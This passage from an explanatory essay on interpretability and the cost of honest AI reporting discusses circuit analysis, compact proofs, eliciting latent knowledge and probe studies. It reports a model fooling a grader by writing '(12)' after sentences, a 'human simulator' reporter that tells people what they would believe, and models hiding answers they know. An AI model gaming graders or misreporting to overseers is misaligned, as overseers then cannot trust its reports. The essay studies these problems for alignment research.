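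score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

(The real network gives the five waves somewhat different strengths.)

For 100 + 50, the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37. When c is 37, a + b − c is 113, so every wave has completed a whole number of turns and is back at its peak of 1, which makes the total 5. For the neighbouring answer, 38, the total is about −2. A single wave wouldn't separate the answers so clearly. With k = 14 alone, an answer 8 too high would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

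The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and the network's predictions got slightly better when the researchers replaced its scores with the formula's. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. The network's method is essentially the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported in language models.

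But ARC's standard is stricter. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the network's MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Nearly two years later, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for a related network that adds on a clock with 59 hours. The layer estimates the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. Researchers had previously checked such a layer by trying every pair of numbers, whereas Yip and colleagues could put a limit on its error with work proportional to its number of weights.

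### What a proof costs

How much can an explanation save? Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by proving that small networks reach a certain accuracy. They trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The researchers then compared proofs that made more or less use of this explanation:

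| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's main paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also simplify what happens along them | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and guarantees nearly as much. It checks far fewer inputs because, if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones.

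The third proof takes a sixteenth as much computation as the second, but it guarantees a much lower accuracy, even though the networks are just as accurate. A proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which could move a score by 0.01 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they will usually move the score by about 0.1 in total, but a proof has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several steps in a row, these allowances could grow until the proof guaranteed nothing useful. ARC can avoid some of this problem in its estimates by assuming that unrelated errors mostly cancel out.

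Someone also has to write the proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have so far written such proofs by hand, and the difficulty of doing so is the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

### Puzzles inside networks

Better tools may bring these costs down, but there is a limit to what any tool can do for *every* network, because a network can contain a very hard puzzle. Suppose someone is planning a party for up to 30 guests and has a long list of rules. One rule is that if Bob comes, then Ann or Carol must come too. Let each guest's x be 1 if they are invited and 0 if they aren't. A single unit can detect whether a guest list breaks this rule:

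broken = max(0, x_Bob − x_Ann − x_Carol)

This is 1 if Bob is invited without either of the others, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each rule, a final unit can calculate max(0, 1 − number of broken rules). The network then outputs 1 for a guest list that satisfies every rule and 0 for any other list.

Anyone who wants to know whether this network ever outputs 1 has to find out whether the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for all puzzles of this type, and most computer scientists think none exists. In the worst case, the time the known methods take grows exponentially with the number of guests.

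This makes it hard to find the shortest rule that describes a network. If the puzzle has no solution, the shortest rule is "always 0", so a program that could always find the shortest rule could also tell which puzzles have solutions. Finding the smallest part of a network that does the same job as the whole is hard for a similar reason, since a network that always outputs 0 needs none of its units. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that many versions of this second problem are intractable, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

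These results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct, and trained networks may be much easier. Programs routinely solve practical puzzles with many thousands of unknowns, because such puzzles usually have structure to exploit. Training also builds a network through many small improvements, so it seems unlikely to produce a puzzle that does nothing useful until it is complete.

ARC nevertheless takes seriously the worst case, in which a network's weights are so scrambled that studying the finished network would be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code except how it behaves. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms.

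This plan assumes that explaining what a network has learned isn't much harder than training the network to learn it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director argues that this may be true because mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably managed to explain them by hand. Training finds far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find the explanations. The director thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them isn't much harder than training. Even if the assumption holds, explaining a network could take about as many resources as training it did.

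### Paying for a readable network

A full account may take less work if the network is trained to be easier to explain. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could do certain simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

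In one task, the model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could trace the whole method. One unit detects the opening mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Making the models larger improved the balance between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also explained only how the models did a set of narrow tasks, which is far from a full account of any one model.

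## Does tacit knowledge make honest reporting expensive?

An honest AI agent doesn't have to give a full account of its network. It only has to answer the questions people ask, and some researchers argue that this should cost almost nothing beyond what the agent already does. The argument for a cheap readout goes like this:

1. To act well, an agent needs accurate beliefs about whatever its success depends on.
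2. It has to compute those beliefs anyway, in order to choose its actions.
3. An honest answer only states a belief that the agent already has.
4. So honesty needs only a readout, a small channel from belief to speech.

An agent that runs a chemical plant, for example, already has the answer when someone asks whether a valve is open. A comment on the post *how likely is a random agi to be honest* applies the argument to malicious agents too. Even an agent that wants to mislead people has to work out the true answer to plan its deception, so an honest agent would need only part of the same reasoning.

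Lying may also be harder than telling the truth. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to follow an answer with a "confession", which earns reward only for honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is more likely to earn reward. When asked to confess, the model can point to evidence of its cheating, so an honest confession might convince the grader 80% of the time, while a denial would still work only 50% of the time. In one experiment, a model learned to fool a grader that was bad at counting by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same grader judged the confessions, but they still became almost 100% accurate at admitting such failures.

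However, Barak and colleagues also found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. Rewarding honesty encourages a model to report what it already can, but doesn't help if the model can't report the relevant knowledge.

### Using a belief without being able to state it

The argument fails at step 4 if the knowledge is tacit, like a cyclist's sense of balance. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a similar example with a neural network. In an imagined world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws, people train a network on a few hundred days of observations until it accurately predicts how the planets move. Something in the network serves the same function as those laws, but the network only outputs positions, and nobody in that world has the concepts to describe how it calculates them.

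The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term *inaccessible information* for this problem in 2020. He defined information as accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. For example, if a model learns to predict what Alice will say next, people can check its predictions by waiting for her to speak. The model may predict well because it represents what Alice is thinking, but people can't check a report of her thoughts, and the training didn't teach the model to give one. Christiano expected such a report to need almost all the same work as the prediction, plus "last mile" machinery to turn the model's representation into a description.

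The argument that readout takes little work assumes that the last step from knowledge to report is short. Even if it is, somebody has to find the right machinery, and that may take much more work than running it.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, explores this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People can't follow many of the plans because they are too complicated, so they judge each one by its predicted video. If a plan ends with a thief taking the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera, the video would look fine. But the predictor must represent this trick somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video.

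An obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, an extra part that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could answer every training question correctly. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* computes what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

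| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty stand | No | No |
| A theft hidden by a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label the first two cases but not the third, so they can't be sure the training has produced the translator. If they ever label a case wrongly, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

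Choosing the simpler reporter may not help either. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in a vault 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 3 metres high. If the points are a centimetre apart, the translator may have to search about 300 million of them to find the diamond. If they are a millimetre apart, it may have to search about 300 billion. The predictor has already computed what is at each point, so the translator may still add little to the total computation. But the computation the simulator needs depends on how people reason about videos, and needn't grow as the predictor becomes more detailed, so training can still favour the simulator.

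Christiano and colleagues see more hope in limiting the reporter's computing time, because imitating a person's reasoning can be slow, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. But they didn't find a version of this that would always succeed. They also considered using AI assistants to teach people enough to label the third case correctly, which might take far more computation than training the original system. They draw a comparison with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A version that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train.

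In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that no training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because an agent that imitates the evaluation will earn the same feedback as an honest one. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but if nobody measures sunshine, they can't directly reward correct answers about it. Such training might still produce honest agents most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that use the network's internals.

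Tacit knowledge makes a human simulator harder to catch. If an honest reporter says that the diamond is gone and explains the trick with the picture, people can check. If it can say only that the diamond is gone, people who can see the diamond on the screen will probably think it has made a mistake. Correcting that "mistake" in training would push the reporter towards saying what people already believe. A simulator's answers would seem reasonable, much as the explanations in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment matched what strangers guessed. A reporter that never disagreed with people who had seen only the video would be suspect, but on easy questions an honest reporter would agree with them too.

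### How much do models know that they don't say?

Knowledge that nobody can put into words is hard to measure, but researchers have measured a similar gap between what models know and what they report for ordinary facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

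They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output, such as how likely it was to generate the answer, or to call it true when asked. Another score came from a probe, which read the model's activations for the question and answer together. For each kind of score, they measured knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

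One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Chance of generating it | Chance of calling it true | Probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
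| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Across all the questions, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

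This is less useful to someone who doesn't already have the answer. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers gave the right one 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers. Adding the right answer to the list when it was missing raised the probe's figure to 32.0%.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes can beat models' own choices in multiple-choice tests. Some gaps of this kind arise simply because the model strongly favours one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied a small model that was asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model always answered "yes". Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe had a 96% chance of scoring the valid one higher. Comparing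 how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no" for each conclusion worked almost as well, at 89%. That preference was usually weaker for invalid conclusions, but never weak enough for the model to answer "no".

Subtracting one fixed number from this preference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing it four worked examples did about as well. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked the conclusions hardly better than the output did. But a bias towards one answer can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they compared rankings, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change a ranking.

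Larger models also store facts that they can't always recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the preceding text in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

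By these definitions, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. When allowed to think before answering, models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed. In multiple-choice tests, they could recognise the answers to reversed questions about as easily as the answers to direct ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may often be able to recall seemingly hidden knowledge in the right context.

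Reasoning before answering takes extra computation, and part of its benefit seems to come from the computation alone. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, because the model recalled related facts before answering. But when some of those facts were hallucinated, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

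A probe may also help tell whether a model can't answer or is withholding the answer. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and used their internal states to identify which answer each model recognised as correct. This worked 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The signal stayed strong when a model was hiding the answer, but fell to the level seen for unknown facts when researchers had removed the knowledge from the model.

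These results suggest that a readout can take fairly little effort for facts that people can already name. But the researchers had the right answers, so they could train probes and notice when a fact was missing. They couldn't do either for a way of fooling a camera that nobody had thought of.

### Would an honest "I don't know" be enough?

Those who think honest reporting takes little extra work can reply that honesty requires less than the objection assumes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) defines an honest AI system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe. Suppose a model that checks footbridge designs says, "I think this one is unsafe, but I don't know how I can tell." If the model believes this, the answer is honest, even if the model has no access to its own method. Training it always to give a reason could make things worse, because it might cite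 the bolts when they had nothing to do with its judgment.

But Evans and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy this definition simply by having no beliefs and never saying anything. They therefore want developers to increase both the chance that a system's statements are true and the chance that it will state a truth when asked. The footbridge model gives a useful warning, but it can't help an engineer who asks what to repair.

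Another reply is that an overseer may need to know only about outcomes. The engineer mainly wants to know whether the bridge will stand. If the model had rejected 40 earlier designs and 36 of them had failed load tests, its unexplained verdict would be a good reason to test this one. Similarly, anyone who learns that a plan will lose the diamond can reject it without knowing how the thief fooled the camera. The engineer could also work out part of the reason by changing the design and seeing which changes remove the warning. But whether to trust an unexplained verdict depends on the model's track record. If a fault would take 80 years to appear, the engineer couldn't check the model's past warnings about such faults, and a human simulator's verdict might seem just as good.

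Knowledge of outcomes can be tacit too. Suppose the model designs bridges instead of checking them, and it always avoids a certain joint because bridges that use it tend to fail. When an engineer asks whether the joint is safe, the model reports no opinion, and the engineer uses the joint in another bridge. The model's answer may have been sincere, but it left the engineer unaware of a danger that the model avoids in its own designs.

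Whether the answer was honest depends on what we count as the model's beliefs. Evans and colleagues think a system's beliefs should predict what it does when it acts competently, and correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. By that standard, the model probably believes that the joint is unsafe, so it is wrong to say that it has no opinion. Evans and colleagues give the example of a spokesperson who says something she believes but that others at her company know is false. We might say that the company has lied, even though she hasn't. Partly because of such cases, they prefer to judge AI systems by whether their statements are true.

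Honest reporting may well be easy if it covers only what a system can already put into words, but that won't protect the engineer. Tacit knowledge can make it difficult if it must cover everything the system uses to act, including Christiano's last mile. There may be an easier option in between, where the model reports that it never uses this joint and can't explain why. It would only need to detect its own habit, which some fine-tuned models can already do, though not reliably.
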